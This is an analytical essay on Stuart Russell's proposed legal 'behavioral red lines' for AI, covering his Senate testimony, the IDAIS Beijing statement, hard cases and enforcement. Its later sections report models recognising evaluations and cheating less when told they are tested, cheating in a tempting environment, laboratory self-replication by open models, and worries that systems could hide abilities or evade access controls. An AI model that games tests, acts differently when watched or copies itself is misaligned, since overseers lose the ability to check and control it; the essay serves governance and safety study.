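# Behavioral Red Lines for AI: Stuart Russell's Proposal and the Campaign for International Prohibitions

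## Russell's proposal to the US Senate and the argument for it

Behavioral red lines are proposed legal prohibitions on specific actions by artificial intelligence (AI) systems, such as copying themselves without permission or breaking into other people's computers. The prohibitions apply even when a user requested the action, and the penalty falls on the provider, the company or person that develops the system or puts it on the market. The British computer scientist Stuart Russell presented the idea to the United States Senate in July 2023, though not yet under that name. Others have since taken it up, and in September 2025 the signatories of an open letter, the Global Call for AI Red Lines, asked governments for an international agreement by the end of 2026.

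Russell is a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, where he directs the Center for Human-Compatible AI. With Peter Norvig he wrote *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, a textbook used by more than 1,500 universities, according to *It's time to get rid of the CEO* (Bomke, 2026). The first edition ended with a chapter called "What if we succeed?" Russell told Bomke that he began to take that question really seriously on a sabbatical in Paris between 2012 and 2014. He doesn't accept the label of sceptic, pointing out that someone who makes sure nuclear reactors don't explode is not a sceptic about nuclear energy.

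### Why nobody can read a model's objectives

A language model assigns likelihoods to sequences of words, which lets it predict the next word from the words before it. *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell*, submitted to the US Senate, starts with the simplest kind, which counts pairs of words. Such a model rates "happy birthday" as more likely than "happy under", but the text it generates barely resembles English. A large language model predicts words from far more context. The version of ChatGPT that Russell describes predicted each word from roughly the previous 3,000, using a circuit with 175 billion adjustable numbers, or parameters. Training adjusts those parameters in an enormous number of small steps to improve the predictions on a vast body of text. Developers then train the model further on sample conversations and on people's rankings of its answers, which makes racist remarks and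 advice on weapons rarer but doesn't eliminate them.

An AI agent is a system that plans and acts, for example by sending email, buying things online or running programs, often with a large language model as one component. In 2023 the standard example was Auto-GPT, a program that used the model GPT-4 to carry out several steps without waiting for a person. Rules against AI systems copying themselves or hacking into other computers matter mainly for agents.

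Engineers can inspect every parameter of a trained network, but despite hundreds of research papers on the problem, they mostly cannot tell from the parameters how it arrives at its outputs. Russell argues that its objectives are similarly hard to determine. People write to persuade, sell or win affection, and a model trained to imitate their writing may acquire similar goals. His example is "Sydney", the chatbot in Microsoft's Bing search engine, which produced pages of declarations of love to the journalist Kevin Roose and urged him to leave his wife.

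That transcript fits the theory, though a model that had only learned the style of many love letters might produce much the same text. In his testimony, Russell says cautiously that models "may be forming their own objectives". The case for his proposal depends only on the fact that nobody can rule out such objectives by looking inside a model.

### The hearing of 25 July 2023

Russell testified before the Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law, alongside Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. Four days earlier, the major AI companies had announced voluntary safety commitments. Russell noted that the companies had listed several kinds of unacceptable behavior but promised only to "give significant attention" to them.

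Russell proposes that if a system exhibits unacceptable behavior, its provider should have to withdraw it from the market immediately and might also have to pay a fine. He names two such behaviors on technical safety grounds: self-replication, in which a system makes a working copy of itself without human authorization, and "cyberinfiltration", or intrusion into other computer systems. To protect the public, he adds defamation of real people. Elsewhere in the testimony, he writes that systems that give guidance on biological and chemical weapons cannot remain on the market, and he suggests a rule against divulging secrets accidentally included in the training data.

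These behaviors are an odd set to put under one rule. If a system copies itself or breaks into other machines, its operators may lose the ability to stop it. Defamation injures a reputation, and recognizing it requires knowing whether a statement is true. It was already a real harm in 2023, as ChatGPT had invented a sexual harassment finding against an American law professor and a bribery conviction for an Australian mayor. In his spoken statement, printed in the U.S. Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), Russell expected developers to plead that the task is too hard, since a language model cannot tell true from false and only aims to be helpful. "This is no excuse," he told the senators. That is a fair point about who should answer for the damage, but a false biography is still a different kind of harm from a program loose on the internet. The examples Russell gave in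 2024 and 2025 do not include defamation.

Taking a product off the market doesn't stop copies that are already running elsewhere. Russell therefore asks for a termination obligation, an idea he takes from the Center for AI and Digital Policy's 2018 guidelines. The provider must have a demonstrably effective way to shut down the system, every copy of it, and any active programs it has created. The provider must use it under set conditions, of which Russell names self-replication. He called this a "kill switch" when he spoke to the senators. Amodei agreed that such a requirement made sense, because the science of testing was immature and a dangerous system would probably pass its tests at least once. The obligation is meant to cover copies on computers the provider doesn't control, but neither Russell nor Amodei explained how the provider would reach them.

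Russell also wants governments to license providers and to register systems, hardware and possibly large training runs. He doesn't think this need be onerous, since an American restaurant needs about ten permits, yet some 50,000 new restaurants open every year. He proposes a new federal agency with the power to make rules, because a statute alone would fall behind the technology. The European Union's AI Act had already needed an unplanned section on large language models. Senator Josh Hawley closed by asking each witness for one or two priorities. Russell chose the agency and the removal of systems that exhibit any of a set of unacceptable behaviors.

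### From "unacceptable behaviors" to "red lines"

Russell was using the new term within two months. At the CogX festival in London that September, he complained that the United States and Britain had "no red lines whatsoever" (Taylor, 2023, *Spies, scientists, defense officials, and tech founders can't agree*). He also said the fine should be 10% of the developer's annual revenue. He first used the phrase in his own formal writing in *Written Statement of Stuart Russell* (Russell, 2023), prepared for a Senate forum on 6 December. By January 2025 he was using the phrase "behavioral red lines" with reporters in Hong Kong (Gu, 2025, *Behavioral red lines highlighted for AI safety*).

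A second slogan appears in the title of a London Futurists podcast episode, *Don't try to make AI safe*, which continues "instead, make safe AI". Russell recorded the episode soon after the international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. He explained the difference between the two approaches in a talk the following summer, *AI: What If We Succeed?* (Russell, 2024). People who try to "make AI safe" accept whatever system the developers give them and then look for ways to control it, as if an alien spaceship had landed and they had to make its contents harmless. Russell thinks this approach is hopeless. To "make safe AI" is to build the system so that its safety follows from its construction.

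The change of slogan went with a change in what he asked of providers.

| Occasion | Behaviors named | What Russell asked for |
|---|---|---|
| Senate testimony, July 2023 | Self-replication, intrusion, defamation, weapons guidance; possibly disclosure of secrets | Immediate withdrawal, possibly fines; a termination mechanism |
| CogX, September 2023 | Self-replication, intrusion | Immediate removal and a fine of 10% of annual revenue |
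| Senate forum, December 2023 | Self-replication, intrusion, disclosure of classified information, defamation | Proof before release; termination and removal after a breach |
| Talk, July 2024 | Self-replication, intrusion, advice to terrorists on biological weapons | Proof before release; perhaps a built-in violation detector and an off switch |
| Hong Kong, January 2025 | Self-replication, intrusion, advice to terrorists on biological weapons | A showing, before release, that the system will not do these things |

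Only self-replication and intrusion appear in every version of the list. In Hong Kong, Russell described the red lines as a result of dialogues on AI safety between Chinese and Western researchers. He had named both behaviors to the Senate in July 2023 and was calling them red lines by September, so the dialogues probably refined and spread an idea he already held.

Russell also still supports the licensing part of the plan. AI Brief's *Stuart Russell warns AI regulation may wait for disaster* (2026) summarizes his 17 June 2026 *Guardian* column, in which he called for licences and minimum safety standards before companies build and release the most advanced systems.

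### The argument

Put together from these texts, the case has four premises:

1. Nobody can write a criterion that picks out only the dangerous systems.
2. Nobody has a design so reliably safe that the law could simply require it.
3. Some behaviors are plainly unacceptable, and legislators can name them.
4. In aviation, medicines and food, the provider must show that a product meets safety criteria before selling it.

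Russell concludes from these points that the law should forbid the named behaviors, require providers to show that their systems will avoid them, and remove any system that exhibits them.

A general safety criterion for AI is hard to write because the technology is so general. Aircraft regulators can start from the requirement that a plane must not touch the ground unless someone wants it to. A general-purpose AI system has countless uses and countless ways of doing harm, and Russell told Handelsblatt (2026) that one can hardly set all of that down in rules. What counts as safe also varies with context and culture. If regulators used a proxy such as model size instead, the rules would cover harmless systems and miss some dangerous ones.

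Russell compares safe design in AI with safe design in nuclear power, where regulators can prescribe a standard reactor because engineers understand the materials and the failure modes. He says the nuclear field once had to show that a design would suffer no more than one major core accident in 10,000 years, and that the figure is now one in 10 million years. Nothing comparable exists for language models. Russell calls the present methods of training them to behave "highly porous", which in reactor terms means that they leak continuously and explode frequently.

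Research by Russell's own group supports his doubts about safe designs better than the metaphor does. The group studied Go programs rated more than 1,000 points above the best human player and found that an average player could beat them with an unusual but legal style of play. A system can perform superbly in familiar conditions and fail badly just outside them, so regulators should be wary of a clean test result.

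The easiest premise to accept is that some behaviors are unacceptable. Few people would defend a product that breaks into strangers' computers on its own initiative. Stating the prohibition exactly is harder than giving examples, and the World Economic Forum's *AI red lines* (2025) is a later attempt to do it.

Russell's argument depends most on the comparison with other industries. Without it, the argument supports only *ex post* regulation, meaning penalties after a breach. The precedent of aircraft and medicines extends the argument to *ex ante* regulation, meaning requirements that a provider must satisfy before release. For defamation, a remedy afterwards may be enough, and courts routinely award one. But if the first breach is an agent spreading copies of itself beyond anyone's reach, a fine afterwards would do little. The case for requiring proof in advance is therefore much stronger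 for self-replication and intrusion than for the rest of Russell's 2023 list.

The recall rule is also meant to redirect some of the industry's money toward understanding its systems, a purpose Russell seems to value at least as much as the prohibitions themselves. He told the senators that roughly $10 billion a month was going into start-ups pursuing human-level AI, about ten times the budget of the National Science Foundation, so no government agency could match the companies' resources. Under the rule, a company would have to keep its product off the market until it could demonstrate that the violation would never happen again. It might go out of business in the meantime, and Russell said at CogX that the rule "puts the existential risk on the company". The company would therefore have a strong reason to find out how its systems work, or to redesign them until it does know.

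This works only if the regulator is hard to satisfy. Otherwise, a provider under pressure could train away the visible symptom, so that the system behaves well on the test that exposed the problem but nobody understands it any better. To rule out that fix, Russell demands a demonstration that the system will *never* repeat the act, but this demand also leads to the most serious objection to his proposal.

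### If no provider can comply

If no company can give the required assurance for any large language model, then a rule forbidding a few acts is in practice a ban on the technology. Russell reports that companies make a version of this complaint, arguing that they cannot make high-confidence statements about the safety of their systems, so the rule would stop them and China would take over the world.

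Russell accepts the first half of the objection. "If that's not possible, so be it," he wrote in his 2023 testimony. In a 2024 talk, he described an imaginary aviation industry that gave up on engines and instead bred larger and larger birds until they could carry passengers. The regulator notes that in every test the birds eat the passengers or drop them in the ocean, and tells the breeders to come back with evidence of safety. The breeders caused their own problem by choosing a technology about which nobody can promise anything. On China, Russell replies that every state has an interest in keeping AI under human control, so agreement should be possible, as it was on the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer.

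The parable answers the charge of unfairness well, but it is weaker on cost because it assumes that somebody has an aeroplane. Russell's research program includes possible aeroplanes, among them systems that remain explicitly uncertain about what people want and so defer to them, and systems that can only take mathematically valid steps of inference. But he conceded in the same talk that his field was not ready to tell people to throw away ChatGPT and use one of these instead. A strict rule would therefore remove useful products without replacing them. Russell values general-purpose AI at about $14 quadrillion, so delay is expensive by his own figures. He argues that "there is no real tradeoff between safety and innovation" because a harmful system is not good AI. That argument doesn't cover a useful system that may be harmless but whose maker can't prove it.

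Others at CogX also raised the burdens of regulation. Alex Younger, a former head of Britain's secret intelligence service, warned that if rules made innovation too difficult, the country would come to depend on China for basic goods and services. David van Weel, a NATO official who wanted regulation quickly, feared that rules fitted to present technology would be obsolete within two years. Younger's objection still applies to red lines, but van Weel's has less force against them than against most AI rules, since breaking into a computer is the same act whatever kind of software does it.

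Russell is not consistent about how much assurance the law would demand. He speaks at different times of "proofs", of "high confidence statements" and of very high probability. The industries he cites do not rely on mathematical proof. Regulators approve medicines on statistical evidence from trials, and the nuclear standard he praises allows a stated rate of accidents. These precedents therefore support a strict numerical limit on how often a system may cross a line, but not a demand for certainty. Under a numerical limit, the rule need not be a ban at all. Providers would have to show by testing that they meet even this limit, and Amodei gave the Senate one reason to doubt that they can. He said it is not easy to find all of a system's bad behaviors without first releasing it widely.

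### Harm within the lines

A system could respect every prohibition on the list and still do great damage. Russell's favorite example of AI gone wrong is the social media algorithm that learned to maximize clicks by manipulating users and polarizing societies, which it did without copying itself or breaking into other computer systems.

Russell replies that the requirements are "necessary but not sufficient conditions for safety", and his testimony also includes other measures, such as giving researchers access to the platforms' data and labeling machine-generated content. This reply is sound as long as everyone remembers that meeting the requirements does not guarantee safety. A provider whose system has passed a government check on red lines will be tempted to advertise it as safe, and a legislature that has passed one AI law may be slow to pass another.

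### Open models, criminals and the hardware check

Russell concedes a larger gap, which is that none of his rules for providers deals with people who deliberately deploy dangerous systems. He regards policing the spread of software as "essentially impossible". Openly released models make the problem worse. A company that runs a model on its own servers can monitor how people use it, change the model or cut off a user. Amodei reminded the senators that the company loses these abilities once anyone can download the model.

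In December 2023 Russell proposed that every copy of an open model should register itself and contain termination code that a regulator could activate. The main reason to doubt this proposal is that someone who can remove an open model's trained-in refusals can presumably remove the termination code too, and Russell notes in the same statement that removing the refusals is "trivially easy". At the hearing he also suggested making the publisher liable. He argued that a company that sold enriched uranium in supermarkets would not escape blame by printing a warning on the packet.

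Russell's more ambitious answer is to change the computers. Today a machine runs any program unless something marks it as malicious. Russell would have the machine run a program only after establishing that it is safe. In the simplest version, the hardware checks for a cryptographic signature from an authorized producer, as many web browsers already do. The stronger version uses proof-carrying code, a technique from the 1990s in which a program comes with a mathematical proof that it has certain properties. Constructing the proof may be hard, but the hardware can check it quickly, and no licensing authority is needed. Chip manufacturing is a natural point of control, because only a few companies can make advanced chips, in plants that cost tens of billions of dollars. To speed up the change, Russell suggests that software vendors release products that run only on the new machines.

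Russell admits that the switch would be "a huge lift". The stronger version has a deeper problem, because a proof needs an exact statement of what it proves. Programmers can write such a statement for properties such as a program keeping to its own area of memory. Nobody can yet write one for "will not break into other computers" for a large language model, let alone prove it, and this same ignorance led Russell to propose red lines. Only the signature check could be available soon. It would hinder criminals, but somebody would have to decide who may sign, which would bring back the licensing authority that Russell hoped the hardware would make unnecessary.

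## What counts as a behavioral red line

Before a regulator can recall a product for breaking into computers, someone must define exactly what breaking in means. In a March 2025 World Economic Forum article, Russell and eight co-authors describe what a usable rule would look like. They define unacceptable behaviors as actions an AI system must not take, whether or not they serve a human request.

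### Behaviors, uses and capabilities

Their example is an agent that spies through a webcam. Suppose an office worker asks an agent to find a good time to call a colleague, and the agent turns on the colleague's camera to see whether she is at her desk. The request was legitimate, and the worker never mentioned a camera. Under a behavioral red line against unauthorized surveillance, the provider is still answerable, and would be even if the worker had asked the agent to use the camera.

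A use red line is a prohibition on what people or organizations do with AI. It would apply to an employer who installed the agent to watch the staff, but probably not to the worker who just wanted to make a call. The best-known examples are the prohibited practices in the EU's AI Act. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a September 2025 essay on the OECD's AI policy site, lists subliminal manipulation, the exploitation of people's vulnerabilities, indiscriminate biometric categorization, social scoring and some real-time biometric identification. Russell drew the same contrast in a 2024 paper, *Make AI safe or make safe AI?*, much of which the blog post *Red Lines* (2025) reproduces. He argues that misuse involves a person's intent, whereas a chatbot can defame someone without anyone intending it to, so the developer has to make sure it can't.

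A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer must add safeguards or stop, whether or not the system has done harm. For the office agent, the developer would need to determine before release whether it can take over cameras on other people's machines. If it can, that requirement applies even though the agent hasn't watched anyone.

In May 2024, sixteen AI developers, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and China's Zhipu, agreed to the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each promised to set thresholds at which a severe risk would become "intolerable" unless mitigated, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if the company could not keep the risk below them. The commitments are voluntary, and each company chooses its own thresholds, with advice from governments and others.

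Anthropic's policy shows how much such a promise can change. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that the original 2023 version committed the company to pause if it reached the next capability level without adequate safeguards. Since February 2026, the company has separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone. It reasons that if one developer stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has four thresholds: two for chemical and biological weapons, one for AI systems in a position to commit sabotage, and one for automated research. The company reaches the last threshold if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if automation has plausibly doubled the pace of AI progress. Anthropic's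 August *Risk Report* (2026) includes updates to both this threshold and the one for novel weapons.

Anthropic can still decide to stop, as it did on 30 November 2026 when it paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up, Eadicicco reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026). But a company can also change a threshold it set itself, which it could not do with a red line in a statute.

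So far, governments have mostly legislated against uses of AI. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that prohibitions in those jurisdictions mostly concern how people use general-purpose AI, and that about half of these prohibitions are in binding law. China has a rule closer to the form Russell proposes, because it puts the burden of proof on providers of generative AI, who must demonstrate that their models will not produce prohibited content on sensitive topics. But censorship is far from what Russell has in mind, so a rule in this form does not guarantee that the right things are prohibited.

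### Three criteria and nine candidates

Russell and his co-authors want a red line to have three properties. It should be clear, so that people can define the behavior well and measure it. Crossing it should be obviously unacceptable, meaning that a violation would do severe harm and plainly offend social norms. It should also be universal, applying consistently across contexts, places and times.

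Russell's 2024 paper argues that a red line should be clear enough for engineers to tell easily whether a system has crossed it, and for a monitor to detect a crossing after release and stop the system. An exact definition also gives the developer something to prove. Nuclear regulators, for instance, define "core uncovery" and "core damage" as physical states of a reactor. The operator calculates how long the plant should run before reaching one of them, and the regulator can then question the assumptions, such as whether two tubes fail independently if the same firm made both. Ordinary people should also see at once why the red line exists, because legislators will then find it easier to impose such a burden.

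The 2025 article adds the condition that compliance should take much more than a simple output filter, a program that checks a system's answers and blocks the bad ones. This condition concerns engineering rather than harm, since a filter added at the end does little to make developers understand their systems. A line could therefore be clear, grave and universal and still be a poor choice because companies can comply easily, though a legislator who simply wants to prevent the harm would count that as an advantage.

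The article lists nine candidate red lines. Russell and his co-authors stress that listing a line does not mean they advocate making it law, or that any system has crossed it. They also concede that weapons advice, defamation and discrimination do not fully meet the criteria. The table applies the same criteria to all nine.

| The system must not | Clear? | Obviously unacceptable? | Universal? |
|---|---|---|---|
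| Copy itself | Yes, once the law settles who may authorize a copy | Not at first sight | Yes |
| Break into computers | Yes, since permission decides most cases | Yes | Largely, though states do it themselves |
| Advise on weapons of mass destruction | No, it depends on who is asking | Yes | Yes |
| Physically attack people | Mostly | Yes | Possibly not in lawful warfare |
| Pass itself off as human | Mostly | Only where it deceives someone | Mostly |
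| Defame real people | No, the law has gray areas | In bad cases | No, laws differ |
| Conduct unauthorized surveillance | Partly, since "improper" is vague | Yes | No, privacy laws differ |
| Disclose private information | Partly | Usually | No, duties to disclose differ |
| Discriminate | No | In principle | No, protected groups differ |

Intrusion meets the criteria best. Self-replication is a clear line but a less obvious one, which is surprising given that it appears in every version of Russell's list. Copying software is common and injures nobody by itself, so an ordinary voter would need the danger explained.

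### The Beijing statement

A year before the article, scientists at the second of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) agreed on a shorter list. These meetings bring together senior Chinese and Western scientists, who issue joint statements. The second took place in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), the organizers' account, lists the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao among those present, as well as governance scholars such as Xue Lan and Gillian Hadfield. On the second day the scientists presented their red lines to senior Chinese officials, who responded with enthusiasm, according to the organizers. Russell signed the statement, as did Zhang Peng, the head of Zhipu, which joined the Seoul commitments two months later.

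IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) has five lines:

- **Replication or improvement:** unless people explicitly approve and assist, no system should "be able to copy or improve itself". The line also covers the creation of new systems that are at least as capable.
- **Power seeking:** no system should take actions to "unduly increase its power and influence".
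- **Weapons:** no system should make people much more capable of designing weapons of mass destruction, or breach the treaties that ban biological and chemical weapons.
- **Cyberattacks:** no system should "be able to autonomously execute cyberattacks" that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm.
- **Deception:** no system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about how likely or able it is to cross the other lines.

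The red lines on replication, cyberattacks and deception prohibit an AI system from having certain abilities, whereas Russell's own proposal prohibits certain actions. Although they are called red lines, they are capability thresholds, and a regulator would have to enforce them differently.

A regulator could enforce a ban on the ability to self-replicate by putting the system in a sealed network, ordering it to make a copy, and failing it if it succeeds, even if it would never do so unprompted. Under a ban on the act of self-replicating, that copy would not be a violation, because the testers authorized it. The regulator would instead need evidence about what the system does in ordinary use, across an enormous number of tasks and with some users trying to trick it. After release, the ban on the act becomes the easier one to enforce, because monitors can detect copying but not an unused ability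 to copy.

Compliance with a ban on the ability is therefore easier to test before release, and violations can be found before anything has gone wrong. But copying files and starting programs on servers are routine skills for any agent that administers computers, so the ban could take many useful agents off the market. Restricting access could avoid this problem, because even a very skilled model can't copy parameters it can't reach. Experts at a London meeting in December 2025 discussed keeping advanced models away from the hardware that hosts them, according to The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks*. They also warned that a capable system might get around such controls or persuade a person to help.

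Failing the copying test also doesn't prove that a system lacks the ability, since it may be hiding what it can do. This is presumably why there is a line against deception. Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences signed the statement, but *Rethinking the Redlines Against AI Existential Risks*, which he wrote with Guan and colleagues, describes the five lines as somewhat ad hoc because they lack a theoretical framework to justify them. That criticism seems fair. The weapons line forbids contributing to a catastrophe, while the deception line protects the regulator's ability to check the other lines, and the statement doesn't explain how these two kinds of rule fit together.

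### Hard cases

**Self-replication.** The experimental paper *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) uses a working definition that requires the system to create, with no human assistance, a separate running copy with the same functionality. A nightly backup scheduled by the operator doesn't count, because the copy isn't running and the operator authorized it. If an agent decided on its own to store its parameters on a rented server abroad, that copy wouldn't count either until it was running, but a regulator would surely want to act sooner.

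Agents that start further instances of themselves present the opposite problem, because dividing a large job among several instances of one model is normal practice. Each instance is separate, running and as capable as the original, and no person starts it, so it may well count as self-replication under the experimental definition. The IDAIS wording is stricter still, since it requires human assistance as well as approval. Forbidding this practice would block a lot of useful work for little benefit. A better test is whether the operator authorized the copies and can still shut all of them down. This would normally allow instances on the provider's own servers but rule out one on a machine that nobody assigned to the job.

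An employee might also copy a model to an outside server because the AI recommended it. Neither definition covers this case, because a human approved and made the copy, yet the copy is just as hard to control. The law could recognize approval only from someone who is entitled to give it and whom the system has not misled. This would close the gap, but the regulator would then have to decide whether the AI's advice was honest, which it could not determine from a record of file transfers.

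**Intrusion.** A company hires a security firm to attack its network and report the weaknesses. The firm's agent finds a password that also opens a supplier's server, and uses it to log in. This is intrusion even if the client said "test everything", because the client could give permission only for its own machines. The legal answer is clear, but the agent may have no reliable way to tell who owns a server. The provider could make the agent stop at any address not on an agreed list.

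The IDAIS line covers only attacks that cause serious losses, so the stray visit would not cross it. But it forbids even the ability to carry out such attacks, so it might keep any competent security-testing agent off the market.

Russell and his co-authors accept that what counts as effective weapons advice depends on the user's intent and background knowledge. A pharmacology textbook explains how nerve agents block an enzyme that muscles need. The same explanation from a chatbot helps a medical student, adds nothing to what an expert knows, and might bring a would-be poisoner slightly closer to their goal. Banning specific content doesn't avoid the problem. One suggestion at the London meeting was to stop systems from generating formulas, molecular structures or protein sequences that could be used to make such weapons. Read literally, that would rule out a good deal of ordinary chemistry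 and drug research.

A capability threshold suits this danger better because it can specify the user. Anthropic's lower weapons threshold covers systems that significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree. Researchers can measure that help by comparing what people achieve with and without the system. Existing treaties on biological and chemical weapons also provide the international agreement that most AI rules lack, although they don't settle which answers count as help. The further condition is a problem too, because Anthropic's protections include classifiers, which are similar to the output filter but more elaborate.

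**Defamation.** In the United States, a public figure who sues must show that the publisher knew a statement was false or was reckless about its truth. In England, a publisher who uses truth as a defense must prove it. The same chatbot serves both countries, so what it writes about a politician may be lawful in one and unlawful in the other. The American test is especially awkward because it depends on a state of mind, which nobody can read from a model's parameters. A narrower rule against inventing criminal convictions for real people would be much clearer, but it would leave most defamation to the courts.

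### Too narrow or too broad

The main objection to behavioral red lines is that a clear line catches too little and a broad one forbids useful systems. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers, who were divided over red lines for automated AI research. One said that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the risk. A benchmark score is precise but may have little to do with losing control, while a ban on "self-improvement" could cover a program that optimizes its own code. Another interviewee feared that a line set too early would handicap beneficial work and one set too late would be useless. Five clearly preferred transparency measures, such as mandatory reporting, to rigid limits.

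In September 2025, readers of the AI critic Gary Marcus encountered the other half of the objection. One proposed that no agent should act in a critical situation without human supervision. Another asked how that would apply to a self-driving car, which makes serious decisions almost continuously, and the first reader began to allow exceptions.

*PRISM Risk Signal Framework* (2026) adds that a list of forbidden outputs can never be complete. A ban on instructions for making controlled substances needs an entry for every dangerous output, wording and context, so the list always lags behind new cases. This is a serious problem for the red line on weapons, but much less of one for the red line on intrusion. A new method of breaking in needs no new entry, because the rule prohibits all unauthorized access, whatever the technique.

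The OECD essay gives the best reply to the charge of vagueness. Policymakers first mark out what is definitely acceptable and definitely unacceptable, then use case studies to narrow the gray area until what remains is negligible. Russell's 2024 paper makes this more practical by separating two kinds of definition. An automatic monitor needs an exact definition, which may catch only some violations, while a human regulator can work with what a reasonable person would recognize as a violation. So a monitor could flag every instance of a model on an unlisted machine, and a regulator could deal with the employee who took the AI's advice.

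Detailed rules for each setting would also help. For a business agent, *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) suggests bans on moving money to external accounts without explicit authorization and on deleting audit logs, among other things. Such rules are easy to check, but they have to change with the context, so they are less universal than Russell and his co-authors want.

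The nine authors acknowledge that their lines are narrow and don't cover all undesirable behavior. They are counting on a few lines to improve safety engineering in general. This is the weaker part of the reply, because the clearer a line is, the easier it may be to satisfy with a simple restriction. The list of permitted addresses would have kept the security agent out of the supplier's server, but it would have done little for Russell's larger aim, because no one would have learned from it how the model works.

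The method doesn't work for every line, either. For power seeking, the OECD essay tentatively suggests a ban on actions that leave a system with a "substantially greater capability to achieve goals in future". That ban might well cover an agent that rents more computing power to finish its user's job. Self-improvement is harder still. Participants at the London meeting pointed out that AI systems already help to train and improve other AI systems, which makes any cut-off arbitrary. Even with case studies, somebody has to pick a number. Anthropic picked a doubling of the pace of progress, and a company could argue for months about whether it had passed that point.

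## Enforcing the lines: what tests and incidents show

Even if a legislature settled all these definitions, a regulator would still have to find out whether a system complies with them. Russell and his co-authors propose checks before release, monitoring afterwards and penalties for violations.

### What providers would have to show

Before release, a provider might have to register the system, obtain a licence and pass certification, according to the World Economic Forum article. For certification, it could submit a safety case, which the UK Ministry of Defence defines as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence", that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. To show that an agent won't break into other computer systems, the provider might argue that the agent can reach only approved addresses, that it almost never tries to reach others, and that a monitor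 will stop it if it does. The provider would need evidence for each claim, and the regulator could challenge whichever seemed weakest. The article calls formal proof the "gold standard", but such proof is not yet possible for language models.

After release, monitoring tools would flag violations in real time and could shut the system down automatically. The paper calls for these safeguards even where the safety case looks sound, in case it is wrong. A breach would lead to fines and liability. The paper also says developers, deployers and end users share responsibility, which fits poorly with Russell's rule that the provider is responsible for what its system does, no matter who asked for it. A provider that can pass part of the blame to a customer has less reason to find out how its system works.

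The third IDAIS meeting, in Venice in September 2024, was about how to enforce the Beijing red lines, according to the organizers' summary, *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024). IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) says developers must show their national authorities that the systems they "develop or deploy" will not cross red lines. Models below an "early-warning threshold" of capability would need only limited testing. For models above it, the developer would submit a quantitative safety case strong enough to convince the scientific community, and a state could require independent experts to approve the case before any further training or deployment. Automatic checks would then confirm that the case's assumptions still hold, and shut the model down if someone runs it in an environment the case doesn't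 cover.

In Shanghai in July 2025, the dialogue's participants called for red lines specific enough for states to verify. They wanted the lines to concern behavior, accounting for both a system's ability to do something and its propensity to do it. This partly clears up the confusion in the Beijing list, which mixed forbidden abilities with forbidden acts, but it also requires regulators to measure propensity, which is harder than measuring ability.

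### How much a clean test proves

If a system crosses a line in a fraction *p* of its runs, the chance that it never does so in *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives the highest failure rate consistent with zero crossings at 95% confidence. This rate is roughly 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

If 300 runs produce no breach, they show only that the failure rate is probably below 1%. Showing that it is probably below one in a million takes about three million runs without a breach, or about 4.7 million runs if there is one breach. If the provider retrains the model to remove the fault, the count starts again because the earlier runs tested a different model. Short runs are quick, but agents have misbehaved most seriously on long tasks. Three million ten-hour runs would take one agent about 3,400 years, although a provider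 can run many agents at once.

Even a rate of one in a million may be too high, because an agent service that handles ten million tasks a day would cross the line about ten times a day. Testing alone can support a numerical limit, but it cannot show that a system will *never* cross the line, as Russell demands.

The calculation also assumes that the test runs resemble ordinary use. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body that tests models before release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that this assumption is getting weaker. In one of its tests, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

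A model's suspicion that it is being tested matters only if it changes what the model does. Anthropic's reviewers, using tools that read a model's internal states, linked awareness of being tested to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) criticizes Anthropic for giving little indication of whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

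A small experiment suggests that one model cheats less when it thinks it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment that tempted it to cheat. It cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. The experiment took a couple of days and used one artificial task, and peralice calls it very tentative. If the effect is general, though, more runs won't help, because even three million clean runs would show a regulator only how the model behaves when it thinks someone is checking.

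### Copying itself in the laboratory and on the internet

The best-known experiments on self-replication come from Fudan University in Shanghai. In December 2024, Pan and colleagues tested two openly released models in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*. They gave each model tools for running commands on a computer that already held the model's own files, then told it to replicate itself. Meta's Llama model produced a separate running copy in five of ten trials, and Alibaba's Qwen model did so in nine of ten. The group's 2025 paper extended the experiment to 32 models, of which 11 succeeded. The smallest of those 11 had 14 billion parameters, few enough to run on a personal computer.

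These results show that quite modest models can copy themselves. They are much weaker evidence that a model could escape, because the researchers supplied the files and suitable hardware, and nobody was trying to stop the copy. A model on a company's guarded servers would have to get its parameters out, then find or pay for powerful machines, and keep running after people noticed.

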